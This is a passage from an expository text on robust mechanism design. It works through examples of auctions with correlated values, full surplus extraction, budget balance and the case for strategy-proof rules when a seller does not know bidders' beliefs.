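The result holds even if we allow only beliefs that come from a common prior. Ann is certain of Bob's value in step 2, and this belief comes from a common prior in which Bob's payoff type is w with probability 1 and Ann's follows any distribution. Requiring truth-telling under all common priors is therefore enough to force the ex post condition.

Ann doesn't need to be certain of Bob's value to gain from lying. Under the rule that charges half the winner's report, suppose that Ann's value is 0.8 and she considers reporting 0.5. If Bob's value is 0.4, she saves 0.15, because she pays 0.25 instead of 0.4. At worst, Bob's value lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and she misses a gain of 0.4. If she gives probability 1 − ε to Bob's value being 0.4, her expected gain from the lie is at least 0.15(1 − ε) − 0.4ε, which is positive whenever ε is below about 0.27. Since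 Ann need only be about three-quarters sure that Bob's value is 0.4, a common prior that gives every value of Bob's some chance can produce this belief.

If a lie gains g in one case and loses at most M in any other, it is profitable whenever the probability ε of the other cases is below g/(g + M). Bergemann and Morris prove a version of their equivalence for common priors that give every combination of payoff types a positive probability. The supplement to *Robust mechanism design* extends it beyond models with money payments, under conditions that generalise the main features of those models. One condition bounds differences between allocations, and an example shows that it is hard to do without. Some bound of this kind probably matters because an unlimited loss could outweigh the gain however small ε is.

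A designer who assumes that the bidders share a prior, but doesn't know which one, therefore can't choose a better fixed rule than a designer who assumes no common prior. The fragile assumption in Bayesian mechanism design is that the designer knows which prior the bidders share.

Knowing the prior approximately may not be enough. Dasgupta and Mishra (2020), in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, study rules that assign objects such as rooms by lottery, without money, to people who report how they rank them. If every ranking is equally likely, truth-telling is best on average under a large class of rules. One of them is the probabilistic serial rule, in which everyone acquires shares of their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and each person's shares become their odds of getting each object. Dasgupta and Mishra then require truth-telling to be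 best for every prior close to a given one, among priors that treat people as independent and alike. With one further mild condition, this local requirement implies strategy-proofness. They conclude that with four or more people, no rule can meet the local requirement while also treating people with the same ranking equally and leaving no way to improve everyone's odds. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon obtain a related result for bidders who hold a set of beliefs instead of a single one.

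A designer may want more than a truthful equilibrium. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) studies mechanisms in which every equilibrium of a certain class gives the intended outcome, for all common priors. Strategy-proofness is again necessary. If the mechanism also has dominant strategies, the rule must be non-bossy, meaning that nobody can change what happens to others without changing what happens to themselves. The second-price auction is not non-bossy, because the highest losing bidder can raise the winner's price by bidding more while still losing and paying nothing.

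### When the designer has a choice of outcomes

The theorem of Bergemann and Morris covers rules that fix a single outcome for each combination of payoff types. A rule that allows several acceptable outcomes is called a social choice correspondence. The proof does not extend to correspondences because it relies on the outcomes being the same on every type space. A designer may be able to pick suitable outcomes for each set of beliefs even though no single selection works for all of them.

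Money payments often provide this freedom. Suppose the designer has fixed who gets the painting for each pair of values but can charge whatever she likes. For each w, some payment schedule keeps Ann truthful when she is certain that Bob's value is w. The designer can combine these into one schedule that depends on both reports and keeps Ann truthful at every w. The designer can build Bob's schedule the same way. Neither schedule restricts the other, so she can use both, and the equivalence still holds.

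If the payments have to add up to zero, Ann's payment schedule determines Bob's, and a schedule that keeps her truthful may give him a reason to lie. *Robust mechanism design* gives balanced-budget examples where the equivalence fails because the designer can find a suitable mechanism for each type space but no ex post incentive compatible mechanism.

The budget requirement is severe even in a small example. Ann and Bob have inherited a painting together, so there is no seller to receive payments. Their values lie between 0 and 1. They want the painting to go to whoever values it more, and they want any money to stay between them. A second-price auction meets the first goal but not the second. If Ann reports 0.8 and Bob 0.5, Ann pays 0.5 to someone outside. If she paid Bob instead, he would want to report 0.79 to raise the payment. When both values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the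 winner pays 1/3 on average, which is half the painting's average value to the winner.

No efficient strategy-proof rule always balances the budget. Green and Laffont showed that such a rule pays Ann what the outcome is worth to Bob minus some function h(b), and pays Bob what it is worth to Ann minus some function k(a). The two payments add up to max(a, b) − h(b) − k(a), so the budget always balances only if max(a, b) = h(b) + k(a) for every a and b. Adding the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) makes h(0) + h(1) + k(0) + k(1) equal 0 + 1 = 1. Adding the cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) makes the same sum equal 1 + 1 = 2, a contradiction. Groves and Martin Loeb had noted that balance is often impossible, with exceptions for certain quadratic preferences.

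### The expected-externality mechanism

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by giving up strategy-proofness for Bayesian incentive compatibility. A Groves mechanism pays Ann what the outcome is actually worth to the others, according to their reports. The expected-externality mechanism pays her what it is worth to them on average, under her belief about their types. That amount depends only on her own report, and the others can pay it to her in equal shares without affecting their own incentives.

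For the inherited painting with uniform values, the payments work out as follows.

1. If Ann reports a, Bob gets the painting when his value b is above a. The average worth of this to him is ∫ₐ¹ b db = (1 − a²)/2, and Bob pays Ann this amount.
2. By the same formula, Ann pays Bob (1 − b²)/2, which her report doesn't affect. Its average is 1/3.
3. With a value of v and a report of a, Ann wins with probability a, and her expected payoff is va + (1 − a²)/2 − 1/3.
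4. The derivative with respect to a is v − a, so her best report is v.

If Ann reports 0.8 and Bob reports 0.5, he owes her 0.18 and she owes him 0.375. Ann gets the painting and pays Bob the difference, 0.195, so no money goes to anyone else.

The prior enters in step 1, when the designer averages over Bob's value to set the payment formula. Suppose Ann's value is 0.8 and she believes Bob's is uniform on [0, 0.4], while the formula still assumes [0, 1]. She is sure that any report of 0.4 or more will win, and raising her report above 0.4 reduces what Bob pays her. Her best report is 0.4. Reporting 0.4 instead of 0.8 raises that payment from 0.18 to 0.42, and so her expected payoff by 0.24. If Bob's value is in fact 0.5, he gets the painting although Ann values it more.

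Much smaller errors are enough to make Ann misreport. If her belief about Bob has density f, where the uniform belief has f = 1 everywhere, the derivative of her expected payoff at the truthful report v is v(f(v) − 1), which is zero only if f(v) = 1. If she thinks values near her own are 10% more likely than the formula assumes, she gains by reporting slightly more than her value, and if she thinks they are less likely, by reporting slightly less. Truth-telling is best at every value only if her belief matches the uniform belief in the formula.

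If the formula uses Ann's belief that Bob's value is uniformly distributed, she reports truthfully even if that belief is wrong. Participants don't have to agree with each other either. With three people, the formula can use Ann's belief about Carol in Ann's payment and Bob's different belief about Carol in Bob's payment, so the mechanism works even without a common prior. The designer only has to know what each participant believes, and in equilibrium the participants have to know this too.

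The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that Ann's belief about Bob doesn't depend on her own value. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in the companion chapter *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, admit that this is restrictive, though reasonable if a known random process selected the types. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* they replace it, for finitely many types, with a weaker compatibility condition. Roughly, the condition rules out lies that would shift the joint pattern of reports in the same way whichever participant was lying. With such lies, the designer could not tell whom to charge, and under a balanced budget, charging one suspect means paying another. Economists later showed that with more than two participants, suitable payments exist for almost all beliefs. But the payments depend on the beliefs, so a designer has to know the beliefs to choose them.

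A designer who knows the prior can instead keep strategy-proofness and not require the budget to balance exactly. In the inherited-painting example, she could run a second-price auction, keep the winner's payment, and give Ann and Bob 1/6 each whatever they report. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Second-price auction | Second-price auction with 1/6 to each | Expected-externality mechanism |
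|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling is best | Under every belief | Under every belief | Only if beliefs match the formula |
| Expected payoff with value v, under the uniform prior | v²/2 | v²/2 + 1/6 | v²/2 + 1/6 |
| Money left over | The lower value | The lower value minus 1/3 | None |

The mechanisms in the last two columns give every type the same expected payoff and produce the same expected total value, so they are payoff-equivalent in the terms of *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (2026). That paper studies when every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a payoff-equivalent strategy-proof one, for independent priors. Such an equivalent always exists when values are one-dimensional and payoffs are linear in them. But the strategy-proof version here balances its budget only on average, and only if the prior is right. If both values turn out to be 0.1, the organiser collects 0.1 and pays out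 1/3. A mistaken prior costs the organiser money under this version and makes Ann lie under the expected-externality mechanism.

The expected-externality mechanism can also leave someone worse off than if there had been no decision. In a two-person example from *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, one player pays 43 for a decision worth 30 to him.

### What strategy-proofness leaves out

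Strategy-proofness ensures that no bidder can gain by misreporting alone, but two bidders can still gain by colluding. Suppose Ann's value is 100 and Bob's is 80 in a second-price auction with no reserve. If both bid truthfully, Ann wins and pays 80. If Bob agrees to bid zero in return for 30, Ann pays the seller nothing and gains 70 instead of 20, Bob gains 30 instead of nothing, and the seller loses 80. Bob has no reason to break the agreement, because he would have to outbid Ann and pay 100 to win. The agreement is harder to keep in a first-price auction, because Ann gains from it only if she bids low, and Bob could then outbid her.

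With several goods, even losing bidders can profit from colluding. Suppose Ann and Bob value their portraits at only 30 each. If everyone reports truthfully, Carol wins because her 100 for the pair beats their combined 60. If Ann and Bob both report 100 instead, they get the portraits. Ann pays nothing because the others' total reported value is 100 with or without her, and the same is true for Bob.

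The auctioneer can cheat as well. After seeing Ann's sealed bid of 100 and Bob's of 80, the auctioneer can tell Ann that somebody else bid 99, and she has no way to check. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in a way that no single participant would detect. They study revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders are alike, with independent private values. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round of bids, and the ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is the only one that is both credible and strategy-proof. If Ann suspects the auctioneer will fake a bid just below hers, she expects to pay about her own bid, so her best bid again depends on her beliefs about Bob.

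Strategy-proofness also does not determine how much the seller earns. Truthful bidding is best at any reserve price, but the most profitable reserve depends on how the values are distributed, as the example with values of 40 or 100 showed. The prior is therefore still useful to a seller who wants the highest revenue, even though bidders do not need it.

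## An auction that takes the bidders' whole gain by using the common prior

In a second-price auction with two bidders, the seller receives the losing bid, and the winner keeps the difference between the two values. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 that a seller who knows the common prior can usually take that difference too, if the bidders' values are correlated. She charges each bidder a fee that depends only on what the rival reports. Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy, but whether a bidder wants to take part now depends on their beliefs about the rival's value.

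### The fee

Ann and Bob each value a painting at 1 or 2, in thousands of dollars. The common prior is the same as when the values were 40 or 100, so each bidder thinks with probability 0.8 that the rival's value equals their own. The seller runs a second-price auction and settles ties with a coin toss. If Ann's value is 1, she gains nothing. If it is 2, she gains 1 when Bob's value is 1, so she expects to gain 0.2.

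The seller now adds a fee. Each bidder pays 4/15 if the rival reports 2 and receives 1/15 if the rival reports 1. The table shows Ann's payoff, including the fee, when she reports truthfully.

| Ann's value | Payoff if Bob reports 1 | Payoff if Bob reports 2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | −4/15 | 0.8 × 1/15 − 0.2 × 4/15 = 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 1/15 = 16/15 | −4/15 | 0.2 × 16/15 − 0.8 × 4/15 = 0 |

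Like the term h in a Groves payment, Ann's fee doesn't depend on her own report, so truth-telling is still dominant.

Both types expect zero gain, so the seller gets the painting's full expected value. Both values are 1 with probability 0.4, so the higher of the two values averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The auction alone brings in 1.4 on average, and the fees add 0.1 per bidder, for a total of 1.6.

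The seller solves two equations to find the fee, which is x when Bob reports 1 and y when he reports 2. A value-1 bidder's expected fee must be zero, so 0.8x + 0.2y = 0. A value-2 bidder's expected fee must equal her whole gain, so 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2. The solution is x = −1/15 and y = 4/15. The left sides of the equations differ because the two types hold different beliefs about Bob.

### Telling the truth and taking part

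Suppose Ann's value is 1, but she thinks Bob is equally likely to report 1 or 2. Her expected fee is 0.5 × 4/15 − 0.5 × 1/15 = 0.1. She has nothing to gain from the auction itself, so she stays out. If she had to take part, she would still do best to bid 1, because her beliefs about Bob affect whether she wants to take part but not which bid is best for her.

A participation constraint requires that every type expect at least as much from taking part as from staying away. The fee leaves both types with an expected gain of exactly zero, so a small error in the assumed beliefs can violate the constraint. A value-1 bidder stays out if she thinks the probability that Bob reports 2 is above 0.2, and a value-2 bidder stays out if she thinks it is above 0.8.

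The equivalence theorem of Bergemann and Morris concerns incentives to report truthfully, but a similar argument applies to participation. If Ann must be willing to bid under every belief, she must be willing when she is certain that Bob will report 2, or any other value, so she must not lose money whatever he reports. This is the ex post participation constraint, and a fee of 4/15 on a losing bidder violates it.

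Under that constraint, the seller cannot earn more than 1.5. A value-2 bidder can claim that her value is 1. If the other bidder's value is 1, she then gets the painting half the time and pays at most 1 for it, because a bidder whose value really is 1 must not lose money. The false claim is therefore worth at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to her, and the seller has to leave her at least that much for telling the truth. Each bidder has value 2 half the time, so together they keep at least 0.1 of the 1.6. The seller could avoid this only by refusing to sell when both report 1, which would cost her 0.4. She can earn exactly 1.5 by charging the winner 1.5 when the reports differ and the reported value when they match. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) notes that full extraction is impossible in general when bidders may refuse the deal after learning the outcome.

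*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a related constraint, which requires that participants be willing to take part and report truthfully even when they know what the mechanism's allocations reveal about the state of the world. With private values and money payments, this constraint also stops the designer from taking the full surplus.

*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) attributes the problem to the bidders' precise knowledge of the prior and to a participation constraint that applies only before the results are known. Some critics instead blame the seller's detailed knowledge of the prior, which violates Wilson's advice. The example supports the paper's explanation, because a seller could learn the figure of 0.8 from past sales, but that would not help her if Ann hadn't learned it too.

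### Weak correlation and large fees

Now suppose each bidder believes the rival's value equals their own with probability p instead of 0.8. By the same two equations, each bidder pays p(1 − p)/(2p − 1) when the rival reports 2 and receives (1 − p)²/(2p − 1) when the rival reports 1. The last column of the table shows how much a value-1 bidder expects to lose if she assigns 0.01 too much probability to the rival reporting 2.

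| p | Pays if rival reports 2 | Receives if rival reports 1 | Seller's average revenue | Cost of an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1.60 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.020 |
| 0.51 | 12.50 | 12.00 | 1.745 | 0.245 |

At p = 0.51, the seller takes the whole surplus, but a bidder for a painting worth at most 2 has to risk losing 12.5. At p = 0.5, both types have the same belief, so they expect to pay the same under any fee schedule. The method then fails, and no auction earns more than 1.5 on average. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, call it a fragility that even an arbitrarily small correlation can let the seller take the whole surplus.

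Crémer and McLean noted that a bidder may not have enough money to pay a fee of 12.5, and that one who dislikes risk will want compensation for the gamble. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, reports that Jacques Robert later proved that when bidders are risk averse or have limited funds, the seller's profit changes continuously with the prior. Since bidders with independent values keep some of their gain, bidders with nearly independent values must also keep some under these conditions.

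Collusion is another problem. Suppose p = 0.51 and both bidders value the painting at 2. If both tell the truth, each pays 12.5 and neither gains anything from the painting. If they agree to report 1 instead, each receives 12 and one of them gets the painting for 1, so the seller pays 24 and collects 1. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that when risk-neutral bidders can collude, the outcome again changes continuously near independence.

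### When the method works

The worked example has one equation for each of Ann's types and one unknown for each report Bob can make. With more types, a single fee can match any set of gains as long as no type's list of probabilities is a weighted sum of the other types' lists, where weights may be negative. If the seller doesn't insist on dominant strategies, Crémer and McLean's weaker convex independence condition is enough. It requires only that no type's belief be a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2019) sketch the argument in *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* as follows.

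1. Take one type of Ann's. Because her belief is not an average of the others, there is a bet on Bob's report that costs her nothing on average and costs every other type something.
2. Raise the stakes until every other type would lose more on the bet than she could gain by passing for this type.
3. Charge this type her whole gain and make her take the bet.
4. Do the same for every other type.

In the example, the bet for a value-1 bidder could pay her 1 if the rival reports 1 and cost her 4 if the rival reports 2. A value-1 bidder expects to break even on this bet, but a value-2 bidder who claims a value of 1 expects to lose 3, far more than she could gain from the painting.

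Here Ann's report determines which bet she takes, so whether she tells the truth depends on what she expects Bob to report. Suppose her value is 2 but she thinks Bob will report 1 with probability 0.8. On average, the bet for value-1 bidders now costs her nothing and the mirror-image bet for value-2 bidders costs her 3, so she lies. Neeman makes this point about a similar pair of lotteries, and adds that such lotteries are more open to collusion than a fee that leaves truth-telling dominant.

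Almost every list of beliefs satisfies convex independence if Bob has at least as many possible reports as Ann has types. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny proved in 1992 that, under a similar condition, a seller facing infinitely many types can still make each type's gain arbitrarily small. Lopomo and colleagues give an example in which the seller cannot take quite all of the gain, even if she offers infinitely many contracts.

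If private information is worth nothing to the people who hold it, much of mechanism design studies a problem that a seller can eliminate with side bets. McAfee and Reny wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Real sellers don't seem to run such auctions, and economists have looked for the assumption behind these results.

### Beliefs that reveal values

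Neeman traced the result to the assumption that a bidder's beliefs determine her value, which might not hold even if bidders are risk-neutral and wealthy and never collude. In the example, anyone who thinks Bob will probably report 2 has a value of 2, so a seller who learns Ann's belief also learns her value. The seller can learn her belief at little cost by offering her bets.

Suppose that a few people who value the painting at 1 also put probability 0.8 on Bob reporting 2. Ann now has two types with the same belief, so any fee based on Bob's report costs both types the same on average. If that average is 0.2, the type with value 1 won't take part. Without the fee, the type with value 2 keeps her gain of 0.2.

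No auction avoids this problem. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) proves this in a few lines. The value-2 type can get whatever the seller offers the value-1 type by imitating her. Since the two types share a belief, the imitator expects the same chance q of winning and the same payment. Her expected gain is therefore q × (2 − 1) more than that of the value-1 type, who must expect at least zero to take part. The seller can bring the value-2 type's gain down to zero only if q = 0, which means never selling to the value-1 type.

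Neeman's own example is a public good, such as a bridge, which two people each value at 0 or 1. If beliefs reveal values, a strategy-proof rule with a lottery on the other person's report takes everyone's gain. He then adds a third type, who values the bridge at 0 but has the beliefs of someone who values it at 1, and full extraction fails. He also proves that the probability of building the bridge tends to zero as the group grows if every belief is compatible with every value, including zero, contributions are voluntary, and the cost grows at least in proportion to the group. This holds even if the average person values the bridge at far more than their share of the cost, because most people have almost no effect on the decision and so do better to claim that they don't want it.

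Crémer and McLean have a good reply to the objection that correlation is a special assumption. People who want a bridge probably think that others want it too, and the usual alternative, independence, gives every type exactly the same belief. Neeman accepts this, but objects that a belief can make a value more likely without determining it. He adds that economists and decision theorists have traditionally treated preferences and beliefs as separate, presumably because they come from different mental processes. This separation seems plausible for auctions, since two dealers could easily have the same opinion of what Bob will pay but like the painting to different degrees.

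### How typical such priors are

Crémer and McLean's result covers almost all priors if the number of types is fixed. In the example, the only exception is p = 0.5. Heifetz and Neeman object to fixing the number, since nothing in an auction determines how many types there should be. They also argue that if a seller could reasonably hold either of two priors, she could reasonably hold a mixture of them.

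Heifetz and Neeman prove that beliefs reveal values under a mixture of two priors only if they do so under both. For example, suppose the seller puts weight 0.99 on a prior in which beliefs reveal values and 0.01 on one in which the values are independent. The mixture includes the types from both priors, and those from the second hold the same belief whatever their value, so beliefs no longer reveal values. The priors that allow extraction lie within an outer face of the set of all priors, like an edge of a square, and any step towards a prior off the face leaves it. Heifetz and Neeman also show that these priors are negligible in a sense that extends zero volume to infinite dimensions.

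Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, points out that this isn't strictly comparable with Crémer and McLean's result, because they did not allow mixtures. He shows that extraction is still generically impossible without mixtures if the number of types is not fixed. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, find instead that among priors over all possible beliefs about beliefs, those allowing full extraction are generic in a topological sense.

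These claims can all be true because they use different measures of size. For example, a set of points on a line can have members arbitrarily close to every point and contain a small interval around each member, yet have an arbitrarily small total length. Heifetz and Neeman show that every prior can be approximated arbitrarily closely both by priors with the revealing property and by priors without it.

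The two sides also differ on how much revenue a small mistake in the prior loses. Heifetz and Neeman conjecture that a mechanism designed for one prior generally extracts much less under some priors very close to it. In one of their examples, a mechanism fitted to bidders with value 2 excludes bidders whose values are slightly lower. The fee auction does the same. If Ann's value is 1.99 and she puts 0.8 on Bob bidding 2, she expects to gain 0.198 and pay 0.2, so she stays out. But a discount of 0.02 for each bidder would bring her back and cost the seller only 0.04 out of 1.6. More generally, Chen and Xiong prove that, within a certain class of mechanisms, one that extracts nearly everything under a given prior also does so under all priors close enough to it.

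Real auctions aren't drawn at random from a space of priors, so a seller can't learn much about what to expect from either notion of "typical". It is more useful for her to ask, as Neeman does, whether two people with different values might hold the same belief. Heifetz and Neeman note that without a common prior, if the model allows every possible belief, each belief occurs with every value, so full extraction is impossible.

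### Imprecise beliefs

So far each type has had a single belief. *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) gives each type a set of beliefs and requires truth-telling to be best under every belief in the set. This requirement is Bayesian incentive compatibility when each set contains one belief, and ex post incentive compatibility when each set contains all beliefs. In the paper's main example, which lies between these cases, each belief in a type's set puts weight 1 − ε on the type's reference belief and weight ε on any belief.

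Lopomo and colleagues prove that with a continuum of types, even an arbitrarily small ε can eliminate every rule that is not ex post incentive compatible. The result requires neighbouring types to share a rich enough set of beliefs. It also requires that a higher report never reduce a bidder's chance of winning, whatever the rival's report.

Suppose a seller tries to give two neighbouring types of Ann different bets on whether Bob will report 1 or 2. Let d₁ be the difference between the costs of the two bets if Bob reports 1, and d₂ the difference if he reports 2. Both types might believe that Bob will report 1 with probability 0.79, or with probability 0.81. Neither type may prefer the other's bet under any of her beliefs, so the two bets must cost the same on average under each shared belief. That gives 0.79d₁ + 0.21d₂ = 0 and 0.81d₁ + 0.19d₂ = 0, so d₁ and d₂ are both zero and the bets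 are identical. Applying the same argument to each pair of neighbours shows that all types must get the same bet. The seller can still add a fee that depends on Bob's report, but it must be the same for every type of Ann, and one fee will not in general match the gains of a continuum of types.

With only a few types, the reference beliefs can be far enough apart that small sets around them don't overlap. In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon show that a robust form of full extraction is then still possible. It requires each type to be willing to take part under every belief in her set and to break even under at least one. This can be done if no belief in any type's set is an average of beliefs from the other types' sets. It is impossible when ε is large enough for one type's set to contain all the others. When types have sets of beliefs,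 full extraction is therefore neither typical nor exceptional, in either the topological or the measure-theoretic sense.

In the painting example with ε = 0.1, a value-1 bidder assigns a probability between 0.18 and 0.28 to the rival reporting 2, and a value-2 bidder assigns one between 0.72 and 0.82. A discount of 4ε/15, or about 0.027, on each bidder's fee keeps both types willing to bid under every belief in their ranges. If the reference beliefs are correct, the seller earns 1.547. When ε passes 3/16, the discounts reduce her revenue below the 1.5 she would earn from the auction that never makes anyone lose money. The two ranges meet at one half when ε reaches 0.375.

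Lopomo and colleagues show in the 2021 paper that, even with a continuum of types, a seller can leave every type with almost nothing under every belief in that type's set. This requires the sets to satisfy a similar condition on averages. Sets built by adding a little of every belief usually fail it, because neighbouring types' sets overlap. Sets can avoid the overlap if the seller has a different kind of knowledge, such as the average value each type expects Bob to have. When neighbouring sets overlap substantially, a seller charging people for gains they have already secured can offer only one contract. If her own belief is also in the lowest type's set, she can do no better than a fixed charge equal to that type's gain.

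## Whether a designer who does not know the beliefs should choose a strategy-proof rule

A strategy-proof auction earns the same whatever the bidders believe about one another, as long as they bid truthfully, so a seller who knows nothing about their beliefs can safely use it. She might still do better with a more complicated auction, for example one that asks each bidder what he expects of the others and bases payments on the answers. Chung and Ely wrote *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (2007) because theorists had mostly restricted themselves to simple rules without showing that a seller who drops common-knowledge assumptions would want one.

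### Myerson's optimal auction

Roger Myerson solved the seller's problem in 1981 for bidders with independent private values and a common prior that the seller knows. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) the density. A sale to a bidder with value v brings in at most v. It also forces the seller to leave money with every bidder whose value is higher, because they could claim that their value is v. Myerson subtracted this cost and called the result the virtual value:

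v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

If a bidder's virtual value rises with their value, a condition called regularity, the auction with the highest expected revenue gives the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and the seller keeps it if no virtual value is positive. When the bidders' values come from the same distribution, this is a second-price auction with a reserve price at the value where the virtual value is zero. For values uniform on [0, 1], the virtual value is 2v − 1 and the reserve is 1/2. With two bidders, the seller then earns 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without a reserve.

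Myerson allowed every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism and found that the best one was strategy-proof, but he assumed independent values. When values are correlated and the seller knows the beliefs, an auction with Crémer and McLean's fees raises more revenue than any strategy-proof auction that never makes a bidder lose money.

### A seller who knows the values but not the beliefs

In Chung and Ely's model, a seller has an estimate of how the bidders' values are jointly distributed, perhaps from past sales, but does not know what the bidders believe. She may use any mechanism, including one that asks for beliefs, beliefs about beliefs and so on. She judges each mechanism by its worst case, the lowest expected revenue it could earn under any beliefs compatible with her estimate. Chung and Ely proved that, under a regularity condition like Myerson's, no mechanism has a better worst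 case than the best strategy-proof auction.

The example of the painting that Ann and Bob each value at 1 or 2 shows why. The old common prior, with probability 0.4 for each matching pair of values and 0.1 for each mixed one, is now only the seller's estimate. The best strategy-proof auction in which no bidder ever loses money is the one from the previous section, which earns 1.5 whatever the bidders believe. To show that no mechanism has a better worst case, it is enough to find one set of beliefs under which none earns more than 1.5.

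Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, gives a way to construct such beliefs. A bidder with value v has the same belief about the rival's value that the seller would have if she knew only that the bidder's value was at least v. A bidder with value 2 therefore thinks the rival's value is 2 with probability 0.8, as the seller does. A bidder with value 1 thinks the rival's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, because the seller already knows that every value is at least 1.

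The seller disagrees with the value-1 bidders, so she can offer them a bet that both sides will accept. Suppose anyone who reports 1 must pay 1 if the rival also reports 1 and receives 1 if the rival reports 2. A value-1 bidder considers this fair. The seller thinks the rival will report 1 with probability 0.8, so she expects to gain 0.6. But a value-2 bidder could get the same bet by reporting 1, and would expect to gain 0.6 from it. To keep value-2 bidders truthful, the seller has to leave them 0.6 more. The two values are equally likely, so her gain from value-1 bidders and her loss to value-2 bidders cancel.

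The same cancellation happens for any bet. Let q(a, b) be Ann's chance of getting the painting and t(a, b) her payment when she reports a and Bob reports b.

1. A value-1 Ann must be willing to take part, so 0.5[q(1,1) − t(1,1)] + 0.5[q(1,2) − t(1,2)] ≥ 0.
2. A value-2 Ann must not gain by claiming 1. Multiplying this condition by 0.5, the probability that her value is 2, gives 0.1[2q(2,1) − t(2,1)] + 0.4[2q(2,2) − t(2,2)] ≥ 0.1[2q(1,1) − t(1,1)] + 0.4[2q(1,2) − t(1,2)].
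3. Adding the two inequalities and collecting the payments on the left gives 0.4t(1,1) + 0.1t(1,2) + 0.1t(2,1) + 0.4t(2,2) ≤ 0.3q(1,1) − 0.3q(1,2) + 0.2q(2,1) + 0.8q(2,2).

The left side is what the seller expects to collect from Ann. The right side depends only on who gets the painting, so bets cannot raise this limit. The same inequality holds for Bob. Since at most one of them gets the painting, the seller's expected total is at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.5.

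The fee auction earns 1.6 when its assumptions about beliefs are right, but it does badly here because value-1 bidders with these beliefs stay out. If the seller sets a reserve of 1 and treats an absent bidder as one who reported 1, she earns 1.2.

Chung and Ely's worst-case result is called a maxmin foundation for strategy-proof mechanisms. The argument just given provides a stronger result, a Bayesian foundation: there is a single assumption about beliefs such that even a seller who was sure of it would have no reason to leave the strategy-proof auction. A Bayesian foundation implies a maxmin foundation, because a mechanism's worst-case revenue can't exceed its revenue under any particular beliefs. Chung and Ely also gave an example in which no Bayesian foundation exists.

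If values are independent, the seller learns nothing about Bob's value from the fact that Ann's is at least v. The critical beliefs are then those of the common prior, and Myerson's theorem already provides the Bayesian foundation.

### How strange the critical beliefs are

The value-1 bidders in the example are wrong about their rivals, by the seller's estimate. Pham and Yamashita (2023), in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors*, note that the critical beliefs look very different from those a common prior would produce. They also report a counterexample by Chung and Ely in which the Bayesian foundation fails if the beliefs must come from a common prior. A seller might therefore think the theorem doesn't apply to her if she and the bidders have seen good data on past sales.

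Pham and Yamashita reply that even a tiny disagreement between priors is enough. In their example, values are again 1 or 2, the two bidders' values are equal with probability 2/3, and a fee auction should earn the full surplus of 5/3. Each bidder receives 1/3 if the rival reports 1 and pays 2/3 if the rival reports 2. The bidders' prior differs slightly from the seller's. Where she thinks both values may be 1, they think both may be 0.99, and where she thinks the values may be 1 and 2, they think 1 and 1.99. They agree that both may be 2.

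A bidder whose value is exactly 1 is now certain that his rival's value is 1.99. He expects to lose the auction and pay 2/3, so he stays out. A bidder whose value is 2 is certain that his rival's is also 2, so he expects no gain from the painting and also stays out. If the seller's prior is the true one, nobody bids and she earns nothing. The same happens if the cent is replaced with a smaller amount. Pham and Yamashita prove that if the bidders' priors may differ from the seller's by a positive distance, however small, no auction guarantees more than the best strategy-proof one.

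The theorem relies on a notion of distance that allows Ann to infer Bob's value exactly from a one-cent difference in her own. Few real bidders can reason this way. If the seller trusts that each bidder's belief after learning his value is close to the one she expects, she can do better. The discounted fee auction with ε = 0.1 earned 1.547 in such a case, slightly more than 1.5. So whether a strategy-proof auction is the cautious choice depends on which kind of error the seller fears.

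### Beyond the auction of a single good

The bets cancel only if the tempting lies follow a particular pattern. In an auction for one good, the lie that limits the seller's revenue is always a bidder claiming the next lower value. Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, extended the theorem, under a regularity condition, to any problem with private values and money payments in which the pattern of limiting lies stays the same for every strategy-proof allocation rule and every report by the others. They call this pattern a uniform shortest-path tree because they treat types as points in a network and the limiting lies as the shortest routes through it.

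The condition covers public goods, auctions of several goods when each bidder's private information is a single number, and trade between a known buyer and a known seller. It also covers some cases with two-dimensional information, such as when bidders privately know both what a unit is worth to them and how many units they can handle, provided they can't overstate their capacity.

Li's thesis, whose first chapter is joint work with Chen, gives an example where the condition fails. Ann and Bob each own half a unit of a good, and a broker arranges trades between them for profit. Ann values a whole unit at 18 or 38, and Bob values it at 10 or 30, so either may be the buyer. The table shows the broker's profit under the best strategy-proof mechanism and under an alternative that Chen and Li constructed.

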